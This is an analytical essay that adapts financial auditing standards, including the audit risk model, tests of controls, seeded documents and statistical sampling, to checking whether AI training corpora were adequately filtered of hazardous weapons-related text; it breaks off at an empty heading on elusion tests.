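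Srivastava and Mock read the formula in a way that avoids the absurd result at 100%. They use belief functions, a theory of evidence that separates a lack of assurance from positive evidence of error. On this reading, an inherent risk of 100% means that the auditor has no evidence yet that the accounts are sound, not that the auditor is certain they are wrong. When all the evidence is favourable, the product of the risks is the "plausibility" of a misstatement, which is how far the evidence falls short of ruling it out.

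Unfavourable evidence needs a more complicated formula. Suppose favourable tests have reduced the plausibility of a breach to 10%, and a former employee then gives evidence supporting a breach with a strength of 50%. Under the rule Srivastava and Mock use for combining evidence, the plausibility rises to 18%. This approach probably describes auditors' thinking better than the simple product does. But a security agency would want a prediction of how often its approvals will be wrong, and a plausibility of 10% doesn't mean that one in ten will be.

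In the running example, the developer's estimate of recall implies that 16,400 documents remain. If an auditor believes this estimate, the starting probability of a material error is close to 100%, and the auditor should distrust a clean result. Kinney argued that an auditor who expects a material error would normally estimate its size, so that the client could correct the accounts, rather than test whether it exists. This is another reason for the developer to report an estimate instead of claiming to have removed everything.

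### Shared blind spots

The other well-known criticism is that multiplying the risks treats them as independent. Multiplication is valid as long as each risk takes account of the ones before it. AS 2315 defines the risk for detailed tests this way, as the chance of missing a misstatement that the controls have already missed, although elsewhere it calls the risks "independent". Auditors may instead assess each risk separately and then multiply the results, which can misstate the overall risk.

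The Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 1* (2000) compares two firms that have identical controls, one of them inherently riskier. The controls are more likely to let a material misstatement through at the riskier firm, so its control risk is higher. A filter's control risk likewise depends on the prevalence of hazardous text. A filter with 98% recall meets the limit of 2,000 at 0.01% prevalence but not at 1%, so its control risk is close to zero in the first case and 100% in the second.

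Researchers disagreed about how to deal with this. Leslie reports that Cushing and Loebbecke proposed in 1983 that auditors define inherent risk as conditional on the quality of the controls. Leslie preferred to group inherent risk with preventive controls, which stop errors from occurring, and to separately assess detective controls, which catch errors afterwards. Weak controls don't always mean high risk. A manufacturer can safely leave two-ton concrete supports in an unfenced yard, but a financial institution that left its securities lying on office tables would soon lose them. For a corpus, deciding not to collect text from a certain website is a preventive control, and the filter is a detective one.

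Kinney favoured a single judgement about the chance that a material error occurs and gets past all the controls. Kinney compared the auditor to an airport security worker, who might be able to estimate how often guns get onto planes but can't tell how many passengers would carry one if nobody checked. An auditor of training data is better placed if the developer has kept the unfiltered corpus, because the auditor can sample it to see how much hazardous text there was before filtering.

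Some evidence suggests that auditors allow for dependence in practice. In *Research Summary 2*, Messier and Austen (2000) gave 124 senior auditors and managers eight cases and found that their assessments of inherent and control risk were positively correlated. In *The Audit Risk Model*, Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler (2000) found that experienced auditors took their earlier risk assessments into account when making later ones. These studies show that auditors adjust in roughly the right direction, but not that they adjust by the right amount. The auditors were also working with familiar kinds of accounts, and nobody has comparable experience with hazardous text.

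For a corpus, the dependence between the filter's mistakes and the auditor's is probably more serious. Suppose the auditor searches the whole corpus with a classifier that also has 98% recall, and the developer removes everything it finds. If the two classifiers err independently, the auditor misses 2% of the 16,400 hazardous documents that the filter left, and 328 remain. If they miss the same documents, the auditor finds none of the 16,400.

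To get the total down to 2,000, the auditor's classifier has to catch about 88% of the documents that the filter missed. Even with 98% recall overall, it will fall short if the correlation between its mistakes and the filter's is even slightly above 0.1.

If the auditor uses a classifier like the developer's, the figure is likely to be much closer to 16,400 than to 328. The two classifiers may have been trained on the same public examples, or on labels produced by the same language model. In *Deep Ignorance*, one model both extracted the blocklist's terms and labelled web documents. An auditor who also used that model could repeat any errors caused by gaps in its knowledge. In the Anthropic experiment, a second classifier failed to improve on the first, which is another reason not to assume that two checks are much better than one.

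Classifiers built in different ways may overlap less. The four classifiers in the image experiment together flagged far more pictures than one did alone, but some of the extra pictures were probably harmless, so the disagreement doesn't show how many real mistakes a second classifier would catch.

The audit risk formula also becomes unreliable when the auditor's search has the same weakness as the filter. Suppose the auditor measures a detection risk of 10% on ordinary test documents, but the true figure is 60% for a corpus on which the filter has failed. With inherent risk at 100% and control risk at 50%, audit risk is 30% instead of 5%, and the chance of a breach after a clean result is 37.5%.

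The auditor should measure detection risk on documents that the filter misses. The developer could run its filter on a labelled collection and give the auditor the hazardous documents that got through, and the auditor could count how many its own search finds. Building the search without the developer's word lists, labels or classifier would also help keep it from missing the same documents as the filter. So would having people read a random sample of the corpus, because random selection doesn't depend on any classifier. Human readers can still miss the same documents if they and the developer work from the same faulty definition of hazardous text.

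### The model as a planning aid

Supporters of the model mostly defend it as a guide to planning. AS 2315 says the formula isn't meant to include every factor, and ISA 200 says only that some auditors find such a model useful. Kinney argued that the model shows which factors matter and in which direction each should change the auditor's work. Kinney had heard of a firm that avoided the formula because the samples were too large, but had never heard critics say they avoided it because they wanted larger ones.

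Auditors seem to use their risk assessments. In *Evidential Effort And Risk Assessment In Auditing*, Blay, Kizirian and Sneathen examined work papers from one of the four largest accounting firms and found a significant link between early risk assessments and the audit procedures that followed. In *The Development and Evaluation of Risk-Based Audit Approaches*, Prinsloo (2008) reviewed criticisms of the audit risk model and concluded that auditors should use it only for planning.

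Leslie answered this defence by arguing that auditors should plan with the same model they use to evaluate the evidence. Otherwise an auditor can carry out the whole plan, find nothing wrong and still face more risk than the plan allowed for. The American formula also had no final step for checking the risk the auditor had actually achieved.

Leslie's point is hard to dismiss when the starting probability is high, as it is likely to be for the first audits of training data. The product is still useful for deciding which sources to search hardest. But before giving an opinion, the auditor should calculate the chance of a breach after a clean result, and do more testing if that chance is too high.

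### How much audit risk to accept

ISA 200 requires an "acceptably low" audit risk and AS 1101 an "appropriately low" one, but neither gives a number. The familiar 5% figure comes from an illustration in the appendix to AS 2315. Leslie wrote in 1984 that it seemed to have become a standard anyway.

A risk of 5% looks high when the possible harm is a mass killing. Auditors who examined 20 corpora a year would, on average, wrongly approve one a year at that risk and one every five years at 1%. Leslie also rejected the idea that too much work on safe clients makes up for too little on risky ones, because the people who lose money on a bad audit gain nothing from the good ones. Nor would good audits of other corpora help anyone harmed by a model whose developer can't take back the weights.

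The right level of audit risk depends on how often a wrong approval leads to harm. Suppose one wrong approval in 10,000 leads to an attack that kills 10,000 people. Each wrong approval then causes one death on average, and cutting audit risk from 5% to 1% prevents one death for every 25 audits. If one wrong approval in 100 leads to such an attack, the same cut prevents four deaths per audit. Nobody has a good estimate of this probability, which depends partly on how much a model learns from the surviving text.

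Requiring an extremely low detection risk can give false reassurance. AS 2315 assumes that the risk of an auditor misjudging the items in a sample is negligible. But if there is a 3% chance that labellers have misunderstood the definition in a way that hides a breach, no sample size can bring detection risk below 3%. A regulator that required 0.1% would get a figure that left out the largest source of error.

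In a financial audit, the auditor chooses the acceptable level of audit risk, considering the cost of reducing it and the effect of a misstatement on readers. ISA 200 adds that cost alone does not justify omitting a procedure that has no alternative. For training data, a legislature or regulator should set the maximum audit risk, because the objections to letting auditors set the limit on surviving text apply here too. The argument for letting auditors choose is that they know the evidence best and that a fixed maximum might tempt them to adjust their assumptions until they meet it. Auditors should publish the risk assessments they used to meet the maximum.

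The rule would also have to specify which risk it limits and what the auditor may assume at the start. The table below gives the detection risk an auditor could accept under three possible rules.

| Chance of a breach before testing | Audit risk by the formula of 5% | Chance of a breach after a clean result of 5% | Chance of a breach after a clean result of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 47% | 9.1% |
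| 50% | 10% | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 5.6% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Developers would have a strong incentive to argue for the top row. If the target is a 5% chance of a breach after a clean result, moving from the bottom row to the top would let the auditor's search miss a breach 47% of the time instead of 0.6%. A regulator could prevent this by requiring auditors to assume at least a 50% chance of a breach before searching, unless they had tested the filter and found good reason to assume less.

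## Tests of controls on the filter

An auditor who wants to assume less than a 50% chance of a breach needs evidence that the filter works. Gathering that evidence is called a test of controls. The auditor examines the process meant to keep errors out, whereas in substantive testing the auditor looks for errors in the result.

### Design, implementation and operation

A control is a rule or procedure that a company uses to prevent or catch errors. Suppose a company requires a second manager to approve every payment above £10,000. The design is sound if following the rule would stop improper payments, and weak if staff can avoid it by splitting a £15,000 payment in two. The company has implemented the rule if people use it. The rule operated effectively if staff got the second approval all year, including in August when half the managers were on holiday.

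The PCAOB's *AS 2301*, the American standard on how auditors respond to risk, requires an auditor who relies on a control to have evidence that it was designed and operated effectively for the whole period of reliance. For a corpus, the controls include the word lists, the classifier, the check that every data source went through both, the procedure for granting exceptions, and the limits on who can change the code or the cutoff.

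Most automated controls, such as software that blocks unapproved payments, have malfunctioned if a single item they should block gets through. A classifier with 98% recall misses one hazardous document in 50 even when it works correctly. Those misses are a design weakness, because a control is well designed only if it can prevent a material error when it runs as intended. An auditor could confirm that the filter ran correctly on every file, and 16,400 hazardous documents could still be in the corpus.

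### Procedures for testing a filter

The PCAOB ranks four procedures by how much evidence they ordinarily provide. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Procedure | On payment approvals | On a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask staff how they approve payments | Ask engineers which version ran and who could change the cutoff |
| Observation | Watch a manager approve some | Watch a batch of documents go through |
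| Inspection | Read the signed approvals | Read the specification, code, logs and list of exceptions |
| Reperformance | Check the same invoices again | Rerun the filter on a sample of its input and compare the decisions |

Inquiry alone is never enough. Auditors often combine it with observation and inspection in a walkthrough, following one item through the whole process. For a corpus, the auditor could pick a web page from the original crawl and follow it through text extraction, duplicate removal, the blocklist and the classifier to the training files.

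*Deep Ignorance* contains the kind of inconsistency a walkthrough might find. O'Brien and colleagues write in one sentence that they check each document for "two or more" blocklist terms, and in another that documents without "more than two" need no further action. A document with exactly two terms goes to the classifier under the first wording, but straight into the corpus under the second. This is probably just loose wording, and their published code would settle it, but an auditor who worked from the wrong sentence would report many failures that never happened.

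For the weak filter, they also ran the classifier on the annealing data and replaced the removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved. An auditor who traced a single web page would have missed this, so each phase of training needs its own walkthrough.

Reperformance is unusually fast for a filter. A financial auditor can seldom redo a year of a company's work, but O'Brien and colleagues filtered their entire dataset in about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. At that speed, a trillion tokens would take a little under three days. An auditor could rerun the filter on all 820 million documents and compare every decision with the developer's. A few differences near the cutoff could come from rounding on different hardware, but differences far from it would suggest that the developer had used another version of the filter or a different cutoff.

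The auditor also has to confirm that nothing bypassed the filter. In the running example, 820 million documents went in and the filter removed about 69 million, so about 751 million should have reached the model. If the training logs show 759 million, about 8 million came from somewhere else. Even if the totals match, someone could have swapped one file for another. The auditor can rule that out by comparing the cryptographic hashes (short codes that change if a file changes) of the filter's output files with those of the files used in training.

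Exemptions from the filter need a separate check. A developer might exempt a medical encyclopedia, for example, because the filter removes too much of it. The auditor should find out who approved each exemption and how many documents it covered. The auditor should also check for changes to the filter over time. If engineers revised the word list halfway through, tests of the new version provide no evidence about documents that only the old version processed.

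### Attribute sampling

When auditors can't check every use of a control, they use attribute sampling. They define a failure, such as a payment without a second approval, and count failures in a random sample. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of finding none in *n* trials is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

At a failure rate of 5%, the chance of no failures in 59 trials is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. An auditor who tests 59 payments and finds no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. A control with a higher failure rate would have passed the test less than 5% of the time. The chance that the control is sound is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how likely that was before the test.

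A sample of 59 batches is far too small to test whether the whole corpus was filtered. Suppose the corpus is divided into several thousand equal batches, and the auditor samples 59 and finds that all of them went through the filter. Up to 5% of the batches could still have skipped it. If 5% did, and hazardous text is spread evenly, the unfiltered batches would contain 41,000 hazardous documents, about 20 times the limit. A computer can check the records for every batch, so there is little reason to sample.

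### Seeded documents

Auditors can test how much hazardous text a filter misses by planting documents that it should catch and counting how many get through. Checking logs and rerunning code cannot show this. The planted documents should enter at the start of the process, without the engineers knowing which they are. The PCAOB already requires some unpredictability in audits and gives unannounced procedures as an example.

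In the running example, the filter can miss at most 0.244% of the hazardous documents without exceeding the limit of 2,000. For 95% confidence that the true miss rate is lower, *n* has to satisfy

(1 − 0.00244)ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which gives about 1,230 seeded documents, all of which the filter must catch. A random sample of the filtered corpus would have to contain about 1.23 million documents to support the same conclusion. Even in a corpus at the limit, only about one document in 410,000 is hazardous, so nearly all the reading would be of harmless text. With seeds, the auditor starts from known positives, and every document tests the filter.

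The test would easily expose the filter in the running example, but would also reject some good ones:

| True recall | Hazardous documents left | Expected misses among 1,230 seeds | Chance of catching every seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 16,400 | 25 | Almost zero |
| 99.76% | 1,968 | 3.0 | 5% |
| 99.82% | 1,476 | 2.2 | 11% |
| 99.95% | 410 | 0.6 | 54% |
| 99.99% | 82 | 0.1 | 88% |

A filter that leaves 1,476 hazardous documents is within the limit but fails the test 89% of the time. A larger sample would be fairer to the developer. The auditor could allow one miss with about 1,940 seeds, or two with about 2,580, and still have 95% confidence.

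The auditor should choose the sample size in advance. If the auditor starts with 1,230 seeds and adds another 710 only after seeing one miss, a filter exactly at the limit has about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

The seeds also have to be harmless, because auditors would otherwise have to write 1,230 documents about weapons. The simplest kind is an ordinary document containing made-up words that the developer has added to the blocklist for the test. Antivirus companies use a harmless test file in much the same way. These seeds test whether each source passed through the filter, but not whether the filter detects hazardous text.

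The auditor could test the filter by seeding the data with harmless text from a neighbouring subject, like the biology papers in *Deep Ignorance*, if the filter is meant to catch such text as well. Otherwise, the developer could use the same method to build a second filter for a proxy domain such as medicine. The results would provide evidence about the method, but weaker evidence about the filter that the developer actually used. In either case, before training begins, the auditor should remove any seeded text that the filter missed.

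### What the saving costs

The weakest part of the method is the assumption that the filter catches seeds and real hazardous documents at the same rate. Seeds are likely to be synthetic, and synthetic test documents were a poor guide in the Anthropic experiment.

Recall measured on scientific papers may not hold for other kinds of document. A blocklist may miss the informal wording of forums, translations, which can use terms that are not on an English list, and automatic transcripts, which often garble technical words. No one seems to have published measurements of a weapons-related filter on any of these, so it's unclear how much recall would fall.

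If the seeds leave out even a small category of document, an inadequate filter can pass the test. Suppose 5% of the hazardous documents in the running example come from forums, and the filter catches 90% of those and 99.99% of the rest. About 4,180 hazardous documents then survive, twice the limit. If every seed imitates a scientific paper, the filter has an 88% chance of catching all 1,230 seeds and passing. If 5% of the seeds convincingly imitate forum posts, its chance of passing falls to about 0.2%.

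An auditor who doesn't know the right mix can test each source separately, but this takes more seeds. The earlier example allowed 500 surviving documents in each of the corpus's four sources. The auditor would need about 2,400 seeds for scientific papers, 1,200 for technical forums and 1,320 for other web pages. The recipe sites would need none, because they had only 100 hazardous documents to begin with. The total is about 4,900, four times as many as for a single test.

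The auditor also has to know the prevalence of hazardous text before filtering, because seeds measure only the filter's recall. If prevalence were 1% instead of 0.1%, a miss rate of 0.244% would leave 20,000 hazardous documents in the data.

The auditor could estimate prevalence by labelling a random sample of the unfiltered corpus, if the developer has kept it. Suppose 100 documents in a sample of 100,000 are hazardous. The true prevalence is then probably between 0.08% and 0.12%. At the top of that range, the unfiltered corpus would have contained about a million hazardous documents, and the auditor would need about 1,490 seeds instead of 1,230. Labelling the sample also raises the total work from about a thousandth to about a twelfth of what sampling the filter's output would take. The combined confidence is slightly lower too, because either estimate could be wrong.

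Those 100 hazardous documents are better test material than any seed because they are real and came from a random sample of the corpus. But if the filter catches all 100, the auditor can conclude only that its miss rate is below 3%, which could still leave about 24,000 hazardous documents in the filtered data. To collect 1,230 real ones at a prevalence of 0.1%, the auditor would have to label about 1.23 million documents, as many as for sampling the output. Using seeds reduces the work a thousandfold only because someone chooses the test documents, so the test is only as reliable as that choice.

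Seeding is still worth doing because it can prove a filter inadequate with very little effort. If the filter misses 25 of 1,230 reasonable seeds, the developer has a problem whatever the exact prevalence of hazardous text. A perfect score is much weaker evidence that the filter is adequate, so an auditor should be slow to lower the assessed control risk because of it.

### When the standards require each kind of test

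Auditors do not always have to test controls. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 330* (2017), the British version of the international standard ISA 330, requires these tests when the auditor's risk assessment assumes that the controls work, or when substantive procedures alone cannot provide enough evidence. The PCAOB has similar rules, and also requires tests of controls when the auditor needs them in order to rely on the company's information in other procedures.

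The PCAOB says that substantive tests may not be enough when a company processes a significant amount of information electronically. The only evidence is often electronic too, and its quality depends on the controls over it. A training corpus fits this description fairly well. An auditor could in principle read 1.23 million documents, but reading them would not show whether the developer had handed over all the files. The auditor has to test the controls over the list of files to find that out.

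An auditor who does not test the filter has to set control risk at the maximum and do more substantive work. An auditor who does test it still cannot rely on those tests alone. Paragraph 18 of ISA 330 requires substantive procedures for every material class of transactions, account balance and disclosure, however low the assessed risk. AS 2301 has a similar rule for each relevant assertion about a significant account. Tests may not reveal a control's limits, because managers can override controls and people make mistakes. For example, an engineer with a deadline might turn the filter off for one batch, or the auditor might have picked unrealistic seeds.

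Under AS 2301, auditors also may not conclude that a control works just because substantive tests found no errors. If a search finds no hazardous text, the filter may be good, or there may have been very little to remove.

The international rule may change, because in August 2026 the IAASB published a draft of ISA 330 that would delete paragraph 18. The AUASB, Australia's standard-setter, summarises the draft in *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026). Under the draft, auditors could rely on tests of controls alone if inherent risk is not at the higher end of the range, they have not classed the risk as "significant", and the controls reduce it to an acceptably low level. They would also have to judge at the end whether they had enough evidence.

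The case for the change is that auditors must now assess risks more rigorously and should spend their time where those risks are. New Zealand's standard-setter, the XRB, expects more focused audits, but its *Audit evidence & Risk response* (2026) warns that auditors may have to document more of their judgements. In a paper for a March meeting, AUASB staff (2026) called the deletion potentially problematic because risk assessments may be imperfect and controls can fail. They also pointed out that it would leave international rules looser than American ones.

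Comments on the draft are open until December 15, 2026, according to the IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026). The IAASB plans to finish the standard in late 2027, and it would take effect at least 18 months later, so paragraph 18 will stand for some time. The change would probably make little difference to an audit of training data, because inherent risk in the running example is close to 100%, already at the higher end. The staff's objection is also especially strong for a filter, because its most important failures leave no trace in its own records.

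### What internal auditors could contribute

Outside auditors usually arrive late and stay briefly, but many large companies also have internal auditors, who test controls throughout the year and report to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines a similar arrangement for AI developers.

They list records that internal auditors would need for reasonable assurance, several of which concern training data. Lineage records document where data came from and what happened to it. Filtering logs record the rules the developer applied and how much text was removed, and change logs show who altered the training code. To test the filtering logs, they give the example of confirming that the filter found and removed known categories of harmful content.

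That test is useful but incomplete because a log of removals contains only what the filter caught. In the running example, it would list the same 803,600 hazardous documents whether the filter had missed 16,400 others or none. Internal auditors would also need to plant seeds and label samples of the unfiltered data. They are well placed to do both because they can be present when the filter runs and make sure someone keeps a copy of the original corpus.

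Internal auditors also have better access, because they already work inside the company's security systems. Gomez and colleagues point out that auditors who see only written procedures can assess a control's design but not whether it works in practice. A detailed description of a filter is sensitive, since it could help someone evade the filter. For outside auditors, the paper suggests options such as a "clean room", where they can examine material but not take it away.

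Timing the tests is harder because companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year, while Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days. A yearly audit could miss two or three training runs. Gomez and colleagues suggest continuous, automated checks for some technical controls, though these checks would themselves need oversight. Reconciling document counts after every filtering run would be an obvious candidate for automation.

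The main objection is that internal auditors work for the company they audit. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may see this as "marking one's own homework". People who understand filters well enough to audit them may also have helped build them, so the paper recommends a cooling-off period before they audit their own former work. It favours an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. It reports no test of whether such a team would catch a faulty filter.

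An outside auditor could reasonably rely on internal auditors for routine checks, such as matching versions, counts and hashes, after repeating some of them, since these checks have clear answers that are hard to manipulate. The outside auditor should choose the seeds and label the samples independently, because that work depends most on judgement and lenient choices could make a poor filter look good.

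## Substantive testing of the filtered corpus

To estimate how much hazardous text reached the training files, an auditor uses substantive testing, which means reading a random sample of the documents that passed the filter and inferring what the rest probably contain. Testing the filter itself, even thoroughly, can leave that amount unknown.

### From a sample to the whole

XRB's *ISA (NZ) 530* (2011), the New Zealand version of the international standard ISA 530, defines audit sampling as testing less than 100% of a population in a way that gives every item a chance of selection. The auditor then projects the errors in the sample onto the whole population. In an example from PCAOB's AS 2315, an auditor tests 50 items out of 1,000 and finds overstatements of $3,000. The sample is a twentieth of the population, so the projected overstatement is $60,000. The auditor compares this with the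 tolerable misstatement, allowing for the possibility that the true total could be higher.

To find hazardous documents that the filter missed, the auditor should sample the training files, where those documents remain, and not the log of removed documents. AS 2315 applies the same reasoning to unrecorded purchases. It suggests starting from later payments, because checking recorded purchases will never reveal a purchase that nobody recorded.

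Some sampling rules have harsher results for a corpus than for a set of accounts. Under ISA 530, an item that the auditor cannot examine counts as a misstatement. Web crawls include corrupted files and text in languages that few reviewers can read. If one document in 10,000 were unreadable, a sample of 1.23 million would contain 123 of them, and counting those as hazardous would project to 82,000 hazardous documents in the corpus. Under AS 2315, which is less strict, the auditor should consider other ways of testing the unreadable items, such as having them translated, if counting them as errors would change the conclusion.

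Under ISA 530, the auditor may also exclude an error from the projection only in "extremely rare circumstances", with a high degree of certainty that the error is unrepresentative. A developer therefore could not delete the hazardous documents in the sample and declare the corpus clean, because each one represents hundreds of others that nobody has read.

### The zero-finding rule

The smallest useful sample is one in which the auditor finds nothing. If *M* of *N* documents are hazardous, the formula from attribute sampling gives the chance that *n* random documents are all harmless:

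(1 − *M*/*N*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*nM*/*N*).

To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than *M* documents are hazardous, the auditor needs this chance to be at most 5%. Taking logarithms gives

*n* ≥ ln(20) × *N*/*M* ≈ 3*N*/*M*.

At a limit of 5%, this gives the 60 items that PCAOB uses as an example in AS 2315.

For a corpus of 820 million documents and a limit of 2,000 hazardous ones, the auditor has to read 1.23 million documents and find none that are hazardous. With the performance materiality of 1,500, the sample rises to 1.64 million. The filter removed about 69 million documents, so the true samples would be about 8% smaller, but using the round figure keeps the examples comparable. At two minutes per document, reading 1.23 million documents would take 41,000 hours, or about 23 years for one person.

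The test also often fails good developers. A corpus with 1,000 hazardous documents, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of producing a clean sample. The auditor could allow up to three finds at the same confidence, which would raise the chance of passing to 46%, but the sample would grow to 3.2 million documents.

### What drives the cost

The 3 in the rule is ln(1/detection risk). The table gives the sample size for different detection risks and limits.

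| Detection risk | Multiplier | Sample for a limit of 2,000 | Sample for a limit of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 0.94 million | 9.4 million |
| 5% | 3.0 | 1.23 million | 12.3 million |
| 1% | 4.6 | 1.89 million | 18.9 million |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 2.83 million | 28.3 million |

Cutting detection risk fiftyfold, from 5% to 0.1%, only a little more than doubles the reading. Lowering the limit adds far more, since a limit ten times lower needs a sample ten times larger. The separate limit of 50 documents for the most feared class would require a sample of about 49 million documents.

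The number of documents an auditor must read also depends on how likely they think a breach is before testing. Suppose a regulator wants at most a 5% chance of a breach after a clean result. An auditor who initially puts the chance at 90% must read 2.1 million documents, compared with 1.2 million at 50% and about 306,000 at 10%. Good evidence about the filter can therefore greatly reduce the reading required, but an overconfident guess can also reduce it without justification.

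The PCAOB tells auditors in AS 2315 that population size has virtually no effect on sample size unless the population is very small. This is true when the limit is a percentage, but when the limit is a fixed number of documents, the sample grows in proportion to the corpus. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra's training text as more than 10 trillion tokens. If its documents have the same average length and the limit is 2,000 documents, an auditor would have to read at least 12.3 million documents.

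The auditor needs a different test when a developer estimates how many hazardous documents remain instead of claiming to have removed them all. If 16,400 actually remain, a sample of 1.23 million documents should contain about 25 of them. Each sampled document represents 667 in the corpus, so finding 25 gives an estimate of about 16,700, with a 95% range from 10,800 to 24,600. That range is enough to reject a claim that 2,000 remain, but it is far too wide to confirm a reported number to within 2,000. For that precision, the auditor would need to find about 258 hazardous documents, which means reading 12.9 million documents.

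### Sampling by tokens

Auditors often give larger items a greater chance of selection. In monetary-unit sampling, they treat a balance of £10 million as ten million separate pounds, pick some of the pounds at random, and examine the customer account that contains each one. An account of £500,000 is then 100 times as likely to enter the sample as one of £5,000. XRB notes that this directs effort to the larger items and can reduce the sample size. The method suits a search for overstatements, since a large recorded balance can be overstated by more. It is poor at finding large balances that were recorded as small.

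For a corpus, the equivalent is to pick tokens at random and read the documents that contain them. At the average length, 2,000 documents hold 2.44 million tokens, so the zero-finding rule gives 1.23 million draws from a trillion tokens, as before. The auditor needs only 123,000 draws if the hazardous documents are ten times the average length, as scientific papers might be, but 12.3 million if they are a tenth of it, as forum posts might be.

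Possible overstatement grows with the size of a balance, but there is little reason to think that a document's danger grows with its length, so weighting the sample by tokens makes little sense. A short post could be more dangerous than a long paper, and a token-weighted sample would consist mostly of papers and rarely include the post.

Reading only the text around each chosen token doesn't save time either. Suppose each of 2,000 documents contains one hazardous passage of 100 tokens, and the auditor reads windows of 300 tokens. To be 95% sure that at least one window covers a whole passage, the auditor needs to read about 7.5 million windows, or 2.25 billion tokens. Reading whole documents gives the same assurance with 1.23 million documents, or 1.5 billion tokens.

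*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) offers a more useful refinement of weighted sampling. Under *ISA 530* the auditor sets the sample size in advance, but this method gives a running bound on the misstated share of an account that stays valid however many items the auditor has examined. The auditor can stop as soon as the bound falls below the limit, without the penalty for enlarging a sample after seeing the results. The method also uses a bound that needs no statistics, since the total misstatement cannot exceed what the auditor has already found plus everything still unexamined.

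That second bound can be useful in accounting, where 20% of the items may hold 90% of the value. An auditor who has examined those items knows that at most 10% of the value is still in doubt. But after reading 1.23 million documents from the corpus, the auditor would still have about 819 million left, and logic alone could not rule out that any of them is hazardous.

### Sorting documents by risk

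ISA 530 and AS 2315 both suggest that auditors can use a smaller sample if they first divide a varied population into more uniform groups, called strata. An auditor of training data could group documents by the hazard score a classifier gives them.

Sampling from the documents with the highest scores works well for estimating a large residue. Suppose the top 1% of the corpus by score, 8.2 million documents, contains 90% of the 16,400 hazardous documents that survived filtering. A random sample of 100,000 from the whole corpus would contain about two hazardous documents, too few for a useful estimate. A sample of the same size from the top 1% would contain about 180, and the auditor could estimate the number there to within about 15%.

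Showing that few hazardous documents remain in the other 99% is much harder. To bound the number in that group at 200, the auditor would have to read about 12.2 million documents, ten times the 1.23 million needed for the whole unsorted corpus. The auditor could instead allow 1,800 hazardous documents in the low-scoring group and 200 in the high-scoring one. That would require samples of 1.35 million and 123,000, which together still exceed 1.23 million.

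Sorting the documents into groups doesn't reduce the sample needed, because all the missed documents might be in the group the auditor samples most thinly. Unless the auditor can assume something about where they are, the safe design is to sample every group at the same rate, about one document in 667, which again comes to 1.23 million documents.

Dividing the limit among sources can create a lot of work. In the audit risk example, which has four sources, allowing 500 documents in each would require the auditor to read about 72,000 scientific papers, 277,000 forum documents and 3.2 million other web pages at the detection risks given there. The papers are the most dangerous source and one of the quickest to check. Nearly all the work goes on ordinary pages, because there are 700 million of them.

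An auditor could read fewer low-scoring documents if there were good evidence that the classifier gives hazardous text high scores. Seeded documents could provide some of this evidence. But if the classifier has the same gaps as the filter, the hazardous documents that the filter missed will tend to have low scores, and an auditor who reads mostly high-scoring documents is likely to miss them too.

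### Scanning the whole corpus

Sampling can still make sense even though software can read every document. A full scan removes sampling risk, the risk that the sample differs from the whole, but leaves what auditors call nonsampling risk. The PCAOB notes in AS 2315 that an auditor can apply a procedure to every item and still fail to detect a material misstatement.

A classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless documents would flag about 820,000 in the corpus. If it also catches 90% of the 16,400 hazardous documents (14,760), about one flagged document in 57 is hazardous. Reading all the flagged documents at two minutes each would take about 28,000 hours.

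A developer that only wants a cleaner corpus doesn't need to read the documents the classifier flagged. It can delete them all, which would remove about 0.1% of the documents, far less than the 8.42% the filter had already removed. The residue would fall to 1,640, within the limit. But that number depends on the classifier catching 90% of the documents the filter missed, and the scan provides no evidence that it did. If the classifier caught only 50%, 8,200 would remain, though the auditor would see a similar number of flagged documents.

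Financial auditors have started to face the same question as software lets them analyse whole populations of transactions, which PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) addresses. An auditor who flags items for investigation in a test of details has to determine whether the items, individually or together, indicate misstatements or weaknesses in the company's controls. The auditor may sometimes investigate them in groups, for example when exchange rates explain a set of differences between invoices and payments. The amendments apply to financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. According to PCAOB, the SEC approved them in August 2024.

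Grouping would help with 820,000 false alarms. An auditor who found that 300,000 were pages from medical textbooks could deal with them together, after checking enough of them to be sure they were harmless.

During the consultation, some commenters asked the PCAOB whether scanning a whole population and flagging nothing would be sufficient evidence. The PCAOB declined to say, because circumstances vary too much. It wrote that an auditor who uses software to match quantities invoiced to quantities shipped, for example, may also have to examine outside evidence, such as purchase orders and cash receipts. A training corpus has no such records, so the closest equivalent is a random sample that the auditor selects without using the classifier.

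Under the amendments, an auditor who tests only selected items must also consider whether the rest could contain a material misstatement and, if that is reasonably possible, test them too. By that reasoning, an auditor who investigated only the flagged documents would still have to make the same assessment of the other 819 million.

### Searching for known text

An exact-phrase search looks for specific strings of words in a corpus. It is fast, and it raises few false alarms if the strings are long enough. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, used one to look for 500 published maths problems in the full training corpus of OLMo 2, an open language model. The search used a 15-word run from the middle of each problem that was long enough, and found 183 of 346 (53%). With 25-word runs, which are very unlikely to match by chance, it found 77 of 219 (35%).

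Only 8% of the 15-word runs appeared in a large collection of general web text. Anand concludes that most matches were in specialised maths data. An auditor who searched only the web portion of a corpus could therefore miss most copies of a document, even with a perfect list of phrases.

A larger problem is that the search requires a list of extracts from known dangerous texts. With that list, an auditor can check whether a document that the filter removed also appears elsewhere, or whether a notorious text got through, but can't find a dangerous document they have never seen, or a paraphrase or translation of a known one. The list is also sensitive, because it would collect extracts from the most dangerous text in one place.

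### Elusion tests

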